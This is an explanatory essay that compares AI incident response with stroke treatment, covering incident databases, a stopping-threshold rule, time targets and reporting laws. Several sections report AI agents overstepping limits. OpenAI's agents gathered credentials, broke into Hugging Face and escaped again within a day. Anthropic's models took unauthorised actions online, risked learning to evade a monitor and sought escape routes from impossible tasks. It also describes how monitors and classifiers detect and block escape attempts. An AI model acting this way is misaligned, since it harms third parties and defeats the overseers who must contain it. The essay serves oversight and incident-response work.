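The AI Incident Database's website now has a page on reporting lag, which its *Apps and Summaries* defines as the gap between the incident date and the publication of the first report. This measures how long the press took to report the incident, but the developer may have known much earlier or much later. If editors had to use the first report's publication date as the incident date, the lag is zero by definition, though harm probably often went unnoticed longest in these cases.

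Information on responses is scarcer still. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, found that developers and deployers had been asked for responses, but the database contained very few official ones.

The OECD's monitor is even less suitable for measuring delay. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor uses language models to identify incidents in clusters of news articles. It adds new articles to an entry for up to four days, and later ones are likely to appear under a separate event. Software writes the summary when the entry first appears. If a developer takes two weeks to respond, the response may therefore be missing from the original entry.

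The OECD's summary, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, describes images made between 29 December and 9 January, but its web address is dated 23 January 2026. Anyone who used the later date as the onset would conclude that xAI restricted the tool 15 days before the incident began. The summary also calls all of the roughly 3 million images non-consensual, which the CCDH had not established.

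The OECD's proposed reporting framework, by Perset and colleagues, includes the date an incident occurred. To calculate a delay, a database would also need to record when the incident was detected and contained, and how certain each date is.

Even with better dates, public databases would be a poor sample of incidents. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that only some of those reach the database. Hoffmann adds that the database overrepresents cases that attract attention. Publicity probably also pushes developers to act, so responses in the database may be faster than usual. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) concludes from more than 750 incidents that some uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

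### The counterpart of a brain scan

The AI counterpart of a brain scan would be a live measure of how much harm containment could still prevent. In the benefit formula, this is *N* − *H*(*t*), before subtracting the harm the response itself does. Irreversible harm corresponds to the core, and still avoidable harm to the penumbra.

A developer first needs to know the current rate of harm, which it can estimate by checking a random sample of its system's output. Fontana and colleagues did something similar from outside the company, using ten accounts to look at Grok's public replies at random times. They collected about 60,000 conversations a day and had an AI model examine the ones that contained images. A developer could do this more easily from its own logs. If 3% of images were harmful, an hourly sample of 1,000 images would usually contain between 20 and 40 harmful ones, which is precise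 enough to reveal a sudden jump.

The sample needs human checking. The model initially flagged 2,643 conversations, but the final estimate after human annotation was about 1,500. Sampling promptly also helps. The researchers could no longer retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, possibly because users or X had deleted them, and the missing images may have included some of the worst.

A developer also needs to estimate how far the harm could spread, because the current rate shows only the harm happening now. On 30 December, a live count of Grok's images would have given little indication of the fourteenfold increase that followed Musk's post. The potential spread depended on how many people could use the image tool and how many photographs they could alter, and both numbers were very large on X.

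For an agent, the best indicator may be the access it has gained. On the morning of 10 July, OpenAI's agents had not taken any data from Hugging Face's servers, so a count of the harm to the company would have been zero. But they had just found 14 working credentials and shared them. A running list of the credentials agents held and the systems those credentials opened would have shown that a great deal of harm was possible, at a time when nearly all of it could still be prevented.

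Such a measure would be less certain than a brain scan, because a scan examines existing tissue, while part of the harm from an AI incident depends on what people and agents do next. The developer should give a range, from the harm expected if the current rate continues to the harm possible if every person and agent with access is involved. It can check its past ranges against what happened, as stroke researchers checked their scans against patients' later recovery.

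## When does acting at once do more harm than waiting?

A developer that stops a system because of a false alarm takes it away from users without preventing any harm, and a hurried fix can cause new damage. Stroke doctors face both problems, because the drug that dissolves a clot can make the brain bleed, and some patients who receive it have not had a stroke.

### Bleeding after thrombolysis

In the pooled trials that Emberson and colleagues analysed, 6.8% of patients given alteplase had a symptomatic bleed in the brain within a week, compared with 1.3% of those not given it. Under a narrower definition, the rates were 3.7% and 0.6%. Bleeding killed 2.7% of patients given alteplase and 0.4% of the others. Among people treated within 4.5 hours, the extra good recoveries outweighed this harm.

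The risk of a fatal bleed hardly changed with delay. Sandercock and Ricci put it at 2.8% for treatment within 3 hours, 2.5% between 3 and 4.5 hours, and 2.8% after that. Late treatment therefore carries about the same risk but can save less tissue.

Severity made more difference. Fatal bleeds occurred in 0.9% of patients with the mildest strokes and 6.8% of those with the most severe. Someone with a mild stroke will probably recover anyway, so even a 1% risk of death may be too high. Sandercock and Ricci suggest that some people with severe strokes might accept a 4% risk because their outlook is so poor without treatment. They also report that giving aspirin with the drug caused enough extra bleeding to cancel the benefit, so rushing to add a second treatment can be worse than using one.

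### Why the scan comes first

Some strokes happen because a blood vessel bursts. The symptoms can be the same as those of a blocked artery, but a clot-dissolving drug could make the bleeding much worse. The guideline by Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore recommends that doctors scan the brain for bleeding before any treatment to restore blood flow, and that hospitals do the scan as fast as they can, for example within 25 minutes. If an hour's delay means two or three fewer good outcomes per 100 patients, a 25-minute delay means about one fewer. The scan is worth that loss because it rules out the most dangerous mistake, which is giving the drug to a patient whose brain is bleeding.

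Under the guideline, not every check justifies a delay. For example, doctors should not wait for a kidney test before scanning the blood vessels, because the scan's dye seldom harms the kidneys.

Treating a stroke before anyone knows which kind it is can help some patients and harm others. Sandset, Palaiodimou and colleagues (2026), in *2025 update to European Stroke Organisation (ESO) guideline on blood pressure management*, describe INTERACT4, a trial that enrolled 2,303 people in China with suspected strokes and high blood pressure. Ambulance crews gave half of them a drug to lower their blood pressure. Overall, the drug made no difference to disability after 90 days, because the benefit to one group offset the harm to another. It lowered the odds of a worse outcome by 25% among patients with bleeding in the brain and raised them by 30% among those with a blocked artery.

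Even for bleeding strokes, the result depended on how crews lowered blood pressure. In a British trial of a fixed-dose skin patch, the bleed grew in 46% of patients who received the patch and 27% of those who did not, although the difference could have been due to chance. Sandset and colleagues advise against routinely lowering blood pressure before patients reach hospital.

An AI developer can do harm by acting at once when a problem has two possible causes that look alike. Suppose the number of conversations a chatbot has about suicide suddenly doubles. The chatbot may be encouraging suicidal thoughts, or more people in distress may be turning to it and getting good advice. Blocking the subject would protect users in the first case but cut them off from help in the second. Reading a random sample of 50 conversations might take half an hour and would probably show which is happening.

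### Patients treated by mistake

A scan that shows no bleeding does not prove that a patient has a blocked artery. Migraines, seizures and several other conditions can look like a stroke, and doctors call them stroke mimics. *Intravenous Tissue Plasminogen Activator in Stroke Mimics* examined 72,582 patients who received thrombolysis at 485 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. Of these, 3.5% turned out to have had neither a stroke nor a brief blockage that cleared by itself.

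Most of the patients who had not had a stroke came to little harm. Only 0.4% had a symptomatic bleed in the brain, compared with 3.5% of the patients with strokes, and 0.8% died in hospital, compared with 6.2%. They were younger and had milder symptoms, but their risks were still much lower after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

Other studies found more mistakes. The review *Telestroke systems and thrombolysis decisions* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes error rates from 3.5% to 27%. Much of the variation comes from which patients researchers counted and how carefully they checked the final diagnosis. *Predictors and outcomes of stroke mimics in patients treated with intravenous thrombolysis* (Klimbytė, Matijošaitis and Vaitkus, 2025) covers only the hardest cases, in which the first scans showed neither early damage nor a blocked artery. Of 330 such patients at a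 Lithuanian hospital, 37 (11.2%) had not had a stroke. None of the 37 had a brain bleed, and 92% left hospital without symptoms.

Serious harm occasionally happens. In *External validation of stroke mimic prediction scales in the emergency department*, 6.6% of treated patients had a stroke mimic rather than a stroke, and one of them needed urgent surgery for a bleed.

Faster treatment may lead to more of these mistakes. *Characteristics and predictors of stroke mimics in young patients* cites research linking shorter waits for thrombolysis with a higher proportion of mimics among treated patients. But a hospital that never treated a mimic would probably be waiting too long for certainty while its patients with real strokes lost brain tissue. As Zhang and colleagues point out, missing a real stroke usually does more damage than treating a mimic.

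### A rule for stopping first

A developer that receives an alarm can stop the system at once or leave it running while investigating. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *h* the harm added during the investigation if it is real, and *c* the harm done by stopping if it is false.

If the developer investigates first, the expected harm is *p* × *h*. If it stops first, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *c*, because the stop is needless only when the alarm is false. Stopping first is better when:

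*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Rearranging gives:

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

Suppose a needless stop does 10 units of harm, and investigating a real incident before stopping adds 90. Stopping first does less expected harm when the chance that the alarm is real is above 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. If the chance is 20%, the expected harm is 18 units from investigating first and 8 from stopping first. If the chance is 5%, it is 4.5 units from investigating first and 9.5 from stopping first, so the developer should investigate first.

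The same rule applies roughly to thrombolysis. Suppose a further scan would settle the diagnosis but take an hour. Waiting would mean about 2.5 fewer good outcomes per 100 real strokes, while treating at once would cause about 0.4 symptomatic bleeds per 100 mimics. If a bleed is as bad as a lost good outcome, doctors should treat at once when the chance of a stroke is above 14%. If a bleed is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 44%. Doctors have to judge how bad a bleed is before they can use the rule, and an AI developer has to make similar judgements about its users.

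The length of the investigation affects the threshold only if the harm from waiting and the loss from a needless stop grow differently. When both build up at a steady rate, doubling the length doubles *c* and *h* and leaves the threshold unchanged. In the earlier example, harm starts at 1 unit, doubles every two hours at first and levels off at 1,000. Suppose the alarm comes at hour 6 and a needless stop causes a loss of 2 units an hour. The threshold is then 38% if the investigation takes an hour, 19% if it takes six hours and 7% if it takes twelve. When harm compounds like this, a developer that expects a long investigation should stop on weaker evidence.

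The rule assumes that stopping prevents all the harm during the investigation, and it leaves out the harm that stopping does when the alarm is real. It also leaves out partial measures, which may prevent most of the harm while doing much less harm than a full stop, and the effect of one false alarm on how staff respond to the next one. When a fault is new, the numbers may be little better than guesses, but a developer can try a range of values. If the answer is the same across the range, the developer does not need a better estimate before acting.

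### Fixes that cause damage

System administrators have long faced a similar choice about security patches. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) weighs the risk of installing a patch too soon, when it may contain bugs, against the risk of waiting and being hacked. According to LWN's *When should one apply security patches?*, the paper looks for the time when the expected loss from a broken patch equals the expected loss from an attack. The first falls as other people install the patch and find the bugs, and the second rises the longer the flaw stays open.

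Co-author Shostack reports in *Microsoft and Security* that about one patch in six was later replaced, mostly within 30 days. Some of the replaced patches may have done little damage. Shostack also thought that administrators remember the bad patches and forget the ones that work, so they may overestimate the danger of acting quickly. An AI developer's staff could have the same bias, because a needless shutdown is easier to notice than the harm an early shutdown prevented.

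An administrator can wait for others to try a software patch first, but when an AI developer changes a chatbot's system prompt, every user may get the change at once. Unless the developer releases it in stages, nobody finds the problems before it reaches everyone.

A faulty update can do widespread damage when it is released to everyone at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers around the world to help its software detect a new kind of attack. An error in the update made the computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already been affected. Many could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines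 first and noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 would have failed.

A staged release leaves most users with the original fault for longer. Engineers can avoid this by first switching off the harmful feature for everyone, using a control they have already tested. They can then release the new, untested code in stages.

### What people lose when a system stops

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. The removal was a product change, not a response to an incident, but it shows what a sudden withdrawal can do to users. Some said they had lost a friend or a source of emotional support, and others had built their work around the old model. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and he later called its sudden removal a mistake.

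Nobody has measured how much harm the withdrawal did, and the people who complained publicly may not have been typical. But the people most upset by losing a chatbot may also be most at risk from it, because they depend on it. A developer that has to withdraw a model urgently can at least explain why, keep users' old conversations available and direct people in distress to human help. If the danger is less urgent, the developer can give users advance notice.

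Pausing the training of an unreleased model delays the developer but does not take a product away from customers. After its July 2026 incidents, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models on its riskier reinforcement learning environments (sets of training tasks) for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most of this training, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor. Anthropic did not say how much it lost from the pause.

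The pause also gave engineers time to avoid a bad fix. For its security tests, Anthropic had built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Using that monitor in training could have taught models to evade it, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward. Anthropic changed the design to reduce that risk before using the monitor in training.

Stopping tests also hurts safety, since a developer learns less about what its next model can do. Anthropic resumed its cyber tests after adding new safeguards. Restarting too soon can undo the benefit of a pause, as OpenAI found in July 2026, when its agents escaped again within about a day.

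### Lost evidence and early reassurance

A quick response can destroy evidence that investigators need. Shutting down a server erases its working memory, and a careless rollback can overwrite the faulty version. In July 2026, for example, saved files helped OpenAI's responders link the company's agents to the Hugging Face breach. If the responders had wiped the machines as a precaution, they might have lost those files.

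Removing harmful images from public view protects the people in them, but permanently deleting the images may also destroy evidence that victims or the police need. Where the law allows it, a platform can keep a restricted copy.

Saving evidence takes time, and if harm is growing quickly, the developer should not wait for a complete copy before stopping the system. The developer can mostly avoid this conflict by continuously sending logs to separate storage and keeping every released version. Staff should also record which version was running and what they changed. If they edit the prompt, add a filter and roll back the model within the same hour, they may never find out which change worked.

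Early reassurance can do harm too. People who believe a problem is over may stop taking precautions, and a company that has announced a cause may be slower to look for another. Anthropic at first blamed its July 2026 incidents mainly on an internet connection left open by mistake. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so closing an accidental connection would not have prevented those actions. By the end of August, Anthropic also blamed the models' behaviour.

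Even before it is certain, a company can announce what it has switched off and when it will give more information, without promising that the danger has passed.

### Hold first, repair later

Unlike a stroke team, which cannot pause a stroke while it decides what to do, a developer can often pause its system and restart it if the alarm was false. A reversible pause does less harm than a mistaken permanent fix, such as retraining or deleting a model, so it is justified on weaker evidence.

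The hold may not need to cover the whole system. Suppose that in the earlier example, switching off one feature costs 2 units if the alarm is false and prevents 80% of the harm if it is real. The other 20%, or 18 units, still happens. The expected costs are then:

| Chance that the alarm is real | Investigate first | Switch off one feature | Stop the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 9.8 |
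| 5% | 4.5 | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 18.0 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 45.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

The partial hold is the best choice when the chance is between about 3% and 31%. At 10%, where stopping and investigating are equally good under the simple rule, the partial hold has less than half the expected harm of either. Above 31%, the developer should stop the whole system.

Putting an AI system on hold can be harder to reverse than it looks. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave records in two places, and a clinic that relies on an AI system may not be able to make up for an hour without it. Developers can prepare by giving agents safe stopping points and arranging a backup for essential services.

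A hold can also last too long if nobody is responsible for ending it, or end too early under commercial pressure. Deciding in advance what has to happen before the system restarts helps prevent both. Anthropic did something similar in spring 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

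### When staff stop believing the alarm

The main objection to stopping early is that staff learn to ignore alarms that are often false. If developers stop whenever the probability of real harm reaches 10%, as many as nine in ten stops could be needless. Staff who receive ten false alerts for every real one may start closing alerts without checking them properly.

Human reviewers at Anthropic dismissed some real problems in training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic did not say that too many alerts caused the dismissals, but its reviewers were already falling behind. The company is now making flags harder to dismiss and working to make them more accurate. It needs both changes because stricter rules alone would give the same reviewers more work.

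The stopping rule can partly account for this. If each needless stop slows the staff's response to the next real incident and so adds 10 units of expected harm, *c* rises from 10 to 20 and the threshold rises from 10% to 18%. This is a reason to require somewhat stronger evidence before a disruptive stop, but not to ignore weak alarms altogether.

Stroke teams get many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of more than 62,000 people with suspected strokes, about a quarter of whom had a different condition that mimicked a stroke. Hospitals still respond quickly to each case because the first step is a fast examination and a scan, and most people with mimics never receive the drug. A developer can also choose a first response that takes little effort. Software can end a single suspicious test run automatically, as Anthropic's monitor now does, so staff only have to decide about stops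 that would affect many users.

How managers treat a stop that proves unnecessary also matters. Zhang and colleagues argue that a decision to give thrombolysis should be judged by what doctors knew at the time, not by the final diagnosis. If an engineer stops a system because an alarm has a 20% chance of being real and the threshold for stopping is 10%, the decision is right even though the alarm is probably false. An engineer blamed for that decision may wait longer next time. Developers can record the estimate behind each decision and later check whether about one in five of the alarms rated at 20% were real.

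## Which time targets exist, and do they shorten the delay?

In 1998, the main university hospital in Helsinki took 105 minutes to start thrombolysis after a typical stroke patient arrived. By 2011, it took 20 minutes. AI developers began setting their own time targets in 2026, too recently to show much effect. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have also set deadlines for developers, but most are for reporting an incident rather than stopping it.

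### From the hospital door to the drug

Door-to-needle time is the time between a patient's arrival at the hospital and the start of thrombolysis. American guidelines recommended 60 minutes or less, but studies found hospitals treated fewer than 30% of patients that quickly, according to *Door-to-needle times for tissue plasminogen activator administration and clinical outcomes* (2014).

Much of the delay came from doing steps one after another. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Chaudhary, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff in Helsinki started steps earlier or did them at the same time. The ambulance crew phones ahead, so the neurologist is waiting and the scanner is free. On the way, paramedics collect a list of the patient's medicines and the phone numbers of relatives. They take the patient straight to the scanner, without stopping at a bed in the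 emergency department. If the symptoms point strongly to a blocked artery, staff mix the drug before the scan and inject it in the scanner room as soon as the images rule out bleeding. They do not wait for blood-clotting tests if they know the patient takes no anticoagulants.

*Reducing in-hospital delay to 20 minutes in stroke thrombolysis* (2012) covers the 1,860 patients whom the hospital treated between 1995 and 2011. Among patients without a blocked basilar artery, the median wait for the drug fell from 105 minutes in 1998 to 60 in 2003 and 20 in 2011, when 94% received it within an hour. People who had a stroke while already in hospital waited longer than those who came by ambulance, as did people who arrived very soon after onset, because staff had no time to prepare for them.

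Other hospitals copied parts of the method more quickly. NEJM Journal Watch reports that an Australian hospital adopted three of Helsinki's twelve changes during weekday office hours, and its median wait fell from 61 to 46 minutes. Chaudhary and colleagues describe a larger improvement in Melbourne, from 43 to 25 minutes within four months, but they count only patients who arrived during working hours. *Helsinki Stroke Model Is Transferrable With “Real-World” Resources* (Wu, Coleman and colleagues, 2018) reports a wait of 34 minutes in Christchurch, New Zealand, where junior doctors who were not neurologists provided most of the after-hours service. *Three easily-implementable changes reduce median door-to-needle time for intravenous thrombolysis* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that an American centre cut its median wait by 23 minutes. The stroke team there began treating high blood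 pressure itself, stopped waiting for most blood tests and gave the drug in the scanner suite.

### A target for a whole country

In 2010 the American Heart Association launched Target: Stroke, a programme that gave hospitals ten strategies for faster treatment and tools for applying them. Hospitals that joined committed to treating at least half of eligible patients within 60 minutes. The association publicly recognised those that met its standards, giving them an incentive to keep improving. Gregg Fonarow, one of the programme's leaders, said in the interview *Stroke* that the second phase aimed to treat 75% of patients within 60 minutes and at least 50% within 45.

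In *Achieving More Rapid Door-to-Needle Times and Improved Outcomes in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Xian, Xu and colleagues (2022) followed 154,221 patients at 913 hospitals who received alteplase within three hours of stroke onset.

| | 2003–2009, before the programme | 2010–2013, first phase | 2014–2018, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median door-to-needle time | 78 minutes | 66 minutes | 50 minutes |
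| Treated within 60 minutes | 26.4% | 42.7% | 68.6% |
| Treated within 45 minutes | 10.1% | 17.7% | 41.4% |

By the end of the second phase, hospitals treated 75.4% of patients within 60 minutes and 51.7% within 45, just above the goals. According to the 2014 evaluation, the share of patients treated within an hour rose by 1.4 percentage points a year before the programme began in 2010, and by 6.2 points a year afterwards. There was no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, but such a sharp change makes it likely that the programme shortened the delay.

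The programme's effect on patients is harder to judge. From the years before the programme to its second phase, deaths in hospital fell from 10.0% to 6.0%, bleeding complications fell from 5.5% to 3.4%, and the share of patients who went home rose from 35.7% to 49.6%. These changes look too large for faster treatment alone to explain. In the pooled alteplase trials, an hour's delay meant two or three fewer good outcomes per 100 patients, so treating people 28 minutes sooner should produce about one more good outcome per 100. The risk of a fatal bleed also hardly changed with delay in those trials, so faster treatment does not easily explain why bleeding became rarer.

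Better outcomes do not rule out the possibility that hospitals were simply treating lower-risk patients, although Chaudhary and colleagues argue that they do, because such patients would also have better outcomes. Hospitals raised the share of patients who received the drug from 5.6% to 11.7%, and may have included more people with mild strokes. Xian and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and still found an improvement, but general progress in stroke care over 15 years probably accounts for part of it.

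### Taking the scanner to the patient

A mobile stroke unit is an ambulance with a CT scanner and a small laboratory, so its crew can rule out bleeding and start thrombolysis before reaching hospital. Two large trials compared these units with ordinary ambulances.

In B_PROUD, the Berlin fire brigade sent a mobile stroke unit along with an ordinary ambulance whenever one was free. People who called while the units were busy formed the comparison group, so chance largely decided who got one. In *Association Between Dispatch of Mobile Stroke Units and Functional Outcomes*, Ebinger, Siegerink and colleagues (2021) counted a patient in the mobile group even if the dispatcher later cancelled the unit, which happened in 197 of 749 cases. *Prospective, Multicenter, Controlled Trial of Mobile Stroke Units*, by Grotta, Yamal and colleagues, reports the results of BEST-MSU, an American trial that alternated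 weeks of mobile and ordinary care.

| Mobile unit compared with ordinary ambulance | B_PROUD | BEST-MSU |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 749 and 794 | 617 and 430 |
| Median time to the drug | 50 and 70 minutes from dispatch | 72 and 108 minutes from onset |
| Received the drug | 60.2% and 48.1% | 97.1% and 79.5% |
| Little or no disability after three months | 50.9% and 42.3% | 55.0% and 44.4% |
| Dead after three months | 7.1% and 8.8% | 8.9% and 11.9% |

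*A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions* gives slightly different figures for BEST-MSU, with 53.5% and 45.5% of patients having little or no disability. That would reduce the difference from nearly 11 points to 8.

Even the smaller figure is more than one would expect from the minutes saved. At the rate estimated from the pooled trials, treating people 36 minutes earlier should give about 1.5 more good outcomes per 100. The mobile units also treated 18 more patients in every 100, which should add about two, bringing the total to fewer than four. Few patients in the pooled trials received alteplase within an hour, so the estimate may understate how steeply the drug's benefit falls at the start. In Berlin, the odds of recovering with little or no disability were 3.25 times as high for people treated within an hour as for those treated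 after three. But neither mobile-unit trial randomised individual patients, so some of the effect may come from differences between the groups.

Neither trial sped up thrombectomy. Most Berlin hospitals scanned the patient again on arrival because specialists wanted to see arteries that the mobile scanner did not cover, and the repeat scan used up the time saved earlier.

*Treatment first, transport second* pooled 10 studies with 13,110 patients and found a median saving of 26 minutes, with no significant difference in bleeding or deaths. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) notes that the new guideline includes recommendations on mobile stroke units for the first time. These units are expensive, and Chaudhary and colleagues consider them unrealistic for most health systems.

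### The delay before anyone calls

A door-to-needle target does not reduce the delay before a patient reaches hospital, which Chaudhary and colleagues estimate is about half of the delay between onset and treatment. *Recent advances in the management of acute ischemic stroke* cites research in which up to 69% of patients could not receive alteplase because they arrived too late.

In Berlin, the median time from onset, or from when the patient was last known well, to ambulance dispatch was 36 to 39 minutes, nearly twice the 20 minutes that the mobile units saved after dispatch. This underestimates the delay for stroke patients in general, because the trial excluded anyone whose call came more than four hours after onset. In *Mobile Stroke Units Result in Better Outcomes and Can be Cost Effective*, the leader of BEST-MSU calls for research into why families still wait before dialling 911.

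If a developer's target is timed from an alert, it likewise leaves out any delay before the alert. Anthropic could have met any such target in 2026 and still taken seven months to recognise one of its incidents.

### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set two targets for its internal monitoring. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is "surfaced". The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

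If both steps take the full time allowed, the pause comes an hour after the monitor detects the problem. On 19 July 2026, responders began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. Meeting the new targets would have started the shutdown at least four and a half hours earlier, provided the monitor rated the alert as severe.

The second target's default may matter more than its length. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity to a test and advised that the test could continue. Under the new rule, knowing an alert's source is no longer a reason to continue. Staff would have had to pause the activity because it was real. Like the stopping rule in the previous section, this rule allows for some needless pauses.

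When OpenAI announced the targets, it was still building the tools they depend on. One would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page. Another would let responders find and stop every run of a given model or test across the company. Without the second tool, staff can decide to pause within half an hour and then spend days looking for copies, as they did in July.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, an earlier version of OpenAI's monitor reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, so if an agent worked for 20 hours, the review might come 20 and a half hours after the agent started. Such a late review can prevent a second incident but has little effect on the first. SecurityBrief also reports that in five months the system checked tens of millions of coding sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own tests, and none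 at the highest level.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes several automated layers of monitoring as well as the human response. The first layer uses activation probes to detect warning signs in a model's internal activity. Later layers include a model that reviews the agent's work and an automated investigation. More checks can reduce the number of false alarms that reach staff, but each check takes time, which the 30-minute target may not include.

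OpenAI does not appear to have published how often its staff meet either target.

### Blocking an action before it runs

Anthropic's main measure has no time limit because it is meant to act before harm occurs. The monitor for its internal cyber tests is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It can block an escape attempt before the action runs, and it also reacts if an agent unexpectedly gets internet access.

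Such a block works immediately, but only on what the classifier recognises. The share of dangerous actions it catches would therefore be a better measure than an average response time, which would be meaningless. A low share could leave a developer worse off if staff relied on the blocker and stopped reading transcripts. Anthropic has not said what share its classifier catches, or how often it stops a harmless run.

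Coverage is also uneven. By the end of August 2026, a modified version of the classifier protected Anthropic's riskier training tasks, and similar software checked the most autonomous agents its staff used. Anthropic monitored most other internal work by agents after it had happened. The company concedes that its security drive that spring overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

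It has since asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor each run continuously, using a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if a model goes beyond the agreed limits. A second request is closer to preventing strokes than to treating them quickly. Before they begin, these partners should confirm that each task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way out.

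### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published comparable targets for pausing a system. xAI's 2025 risk management framework lists a temporary shutdown among its possible responses to an imminent catastrophe, but gives no deadline. Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted deadlines for reporting incidents when they signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice in 2025. Meta refused to sign the code.

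Publishing results would probably shorten the delay more than publishing targets. Target: Stroke hospitals recorded how long each patient who received the drug had waited for it, so the programme could show whether they were improving. A developer could similarly report the median time from alert to containment, how many incidents it contained within its target time and how many alerts were false.

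A time target for AI developers would need more than one measure. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that a hospital's average wait can get longer because it has improved care by using MRI to treat people with an unknown onset. They also mention a common recommendation to keep stroke mimics below 3% of the patients who receive the drug, so that speed does not reduce accuracy. A developer judged on speed alone could improve its average by opening many trivial incidents and closing them quickly.

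### What the laws require

The table shows the main legal deadlines as of December 2026. The EU's AI Act treats high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, separately from general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines in days.

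| Law | What starts the clock | What must happen | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | Report to a national authority within 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Originally from 2 August 2026; the EU has since moved to postpone the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for most systems |
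| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | First report to the EU's AI Office within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, or 15 for other serious harm | Duty since 2 August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
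| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | Report to the state within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| US Take It Down Act | A platform receives a valid request about an intimate image published without consent | Remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies | Since 19 May 2026 for platforms |

Only the Take It Down Act sets a deadline in hours or days for limiting harm. The AI Act requires providers to correct, withdraw or disable a high-risk system "immediately" if it breaks the rules, but it does not define how soon that is. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no such power, so a developer can file its report on time and keep the system running.

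The Take It Down Act covers real and AI-generated images, but only one at a time. Somebody has to find the image and request its removal before the 48-hour countdown begins. By then, most of the people who will ever see it may already have seen it. The law does not require anyone to switch off the tool that made the image.

The platforms' duty began four months after xAI restricted Grok, so it could not have helped in January. Even if it had been in force, it would not have covered many of Grok's images, because the Act applies only to nudity and sexually explicit conduct and many of the images showed women in bikinis or underwear.

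### How late a report can be

In the Hugging Face intrusion, these deadlines would have fallen after Hugging Face had shut out OpenAI's agents on 13 July and OpenAI had begun stopping its tests on 19 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July. Counting from that day, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, the EU code's five days for a cybersecurity breach on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August.

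The comparison is hypothetical, because the RAISE Act was not yet in force and SB 53 may not have covered the incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day, sooner than any of these laws would have required. The deadlines limit how long a company can wait to report if it would otherwise stay silent.

All the reporting deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the problem, or later. This is fair, since developers can't report what they don't know, but it leaves out the time before they become aware, which is the longest part of the delay. It also gives them little legal incentive to look harder, because a developer that finds nothing has no deadline to meet. Under New York's wording, a company might also postpone the deadline by taking longer to decide whether an event counts as reportable.

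Deadlines in other industries are shorter. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank must send a first notice within four hours of classifying a computer failure or attack as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The 24-hour limit stops the bank from delaying the notice by classifying the incident slowly. AI laws could combine the same two limits.

### Incidents that never start the clock

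Some incidents would not trigger a report however long they lasted. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that most definitions in the AI Act and California's SB 53 require confirmed harm. If someone steals a model's weights, for example, SB 53 generally does not count the theft as a critical safety incident until it has caused serious harm. The developer may know about the theft within hours but never learn what the thief did with the model.

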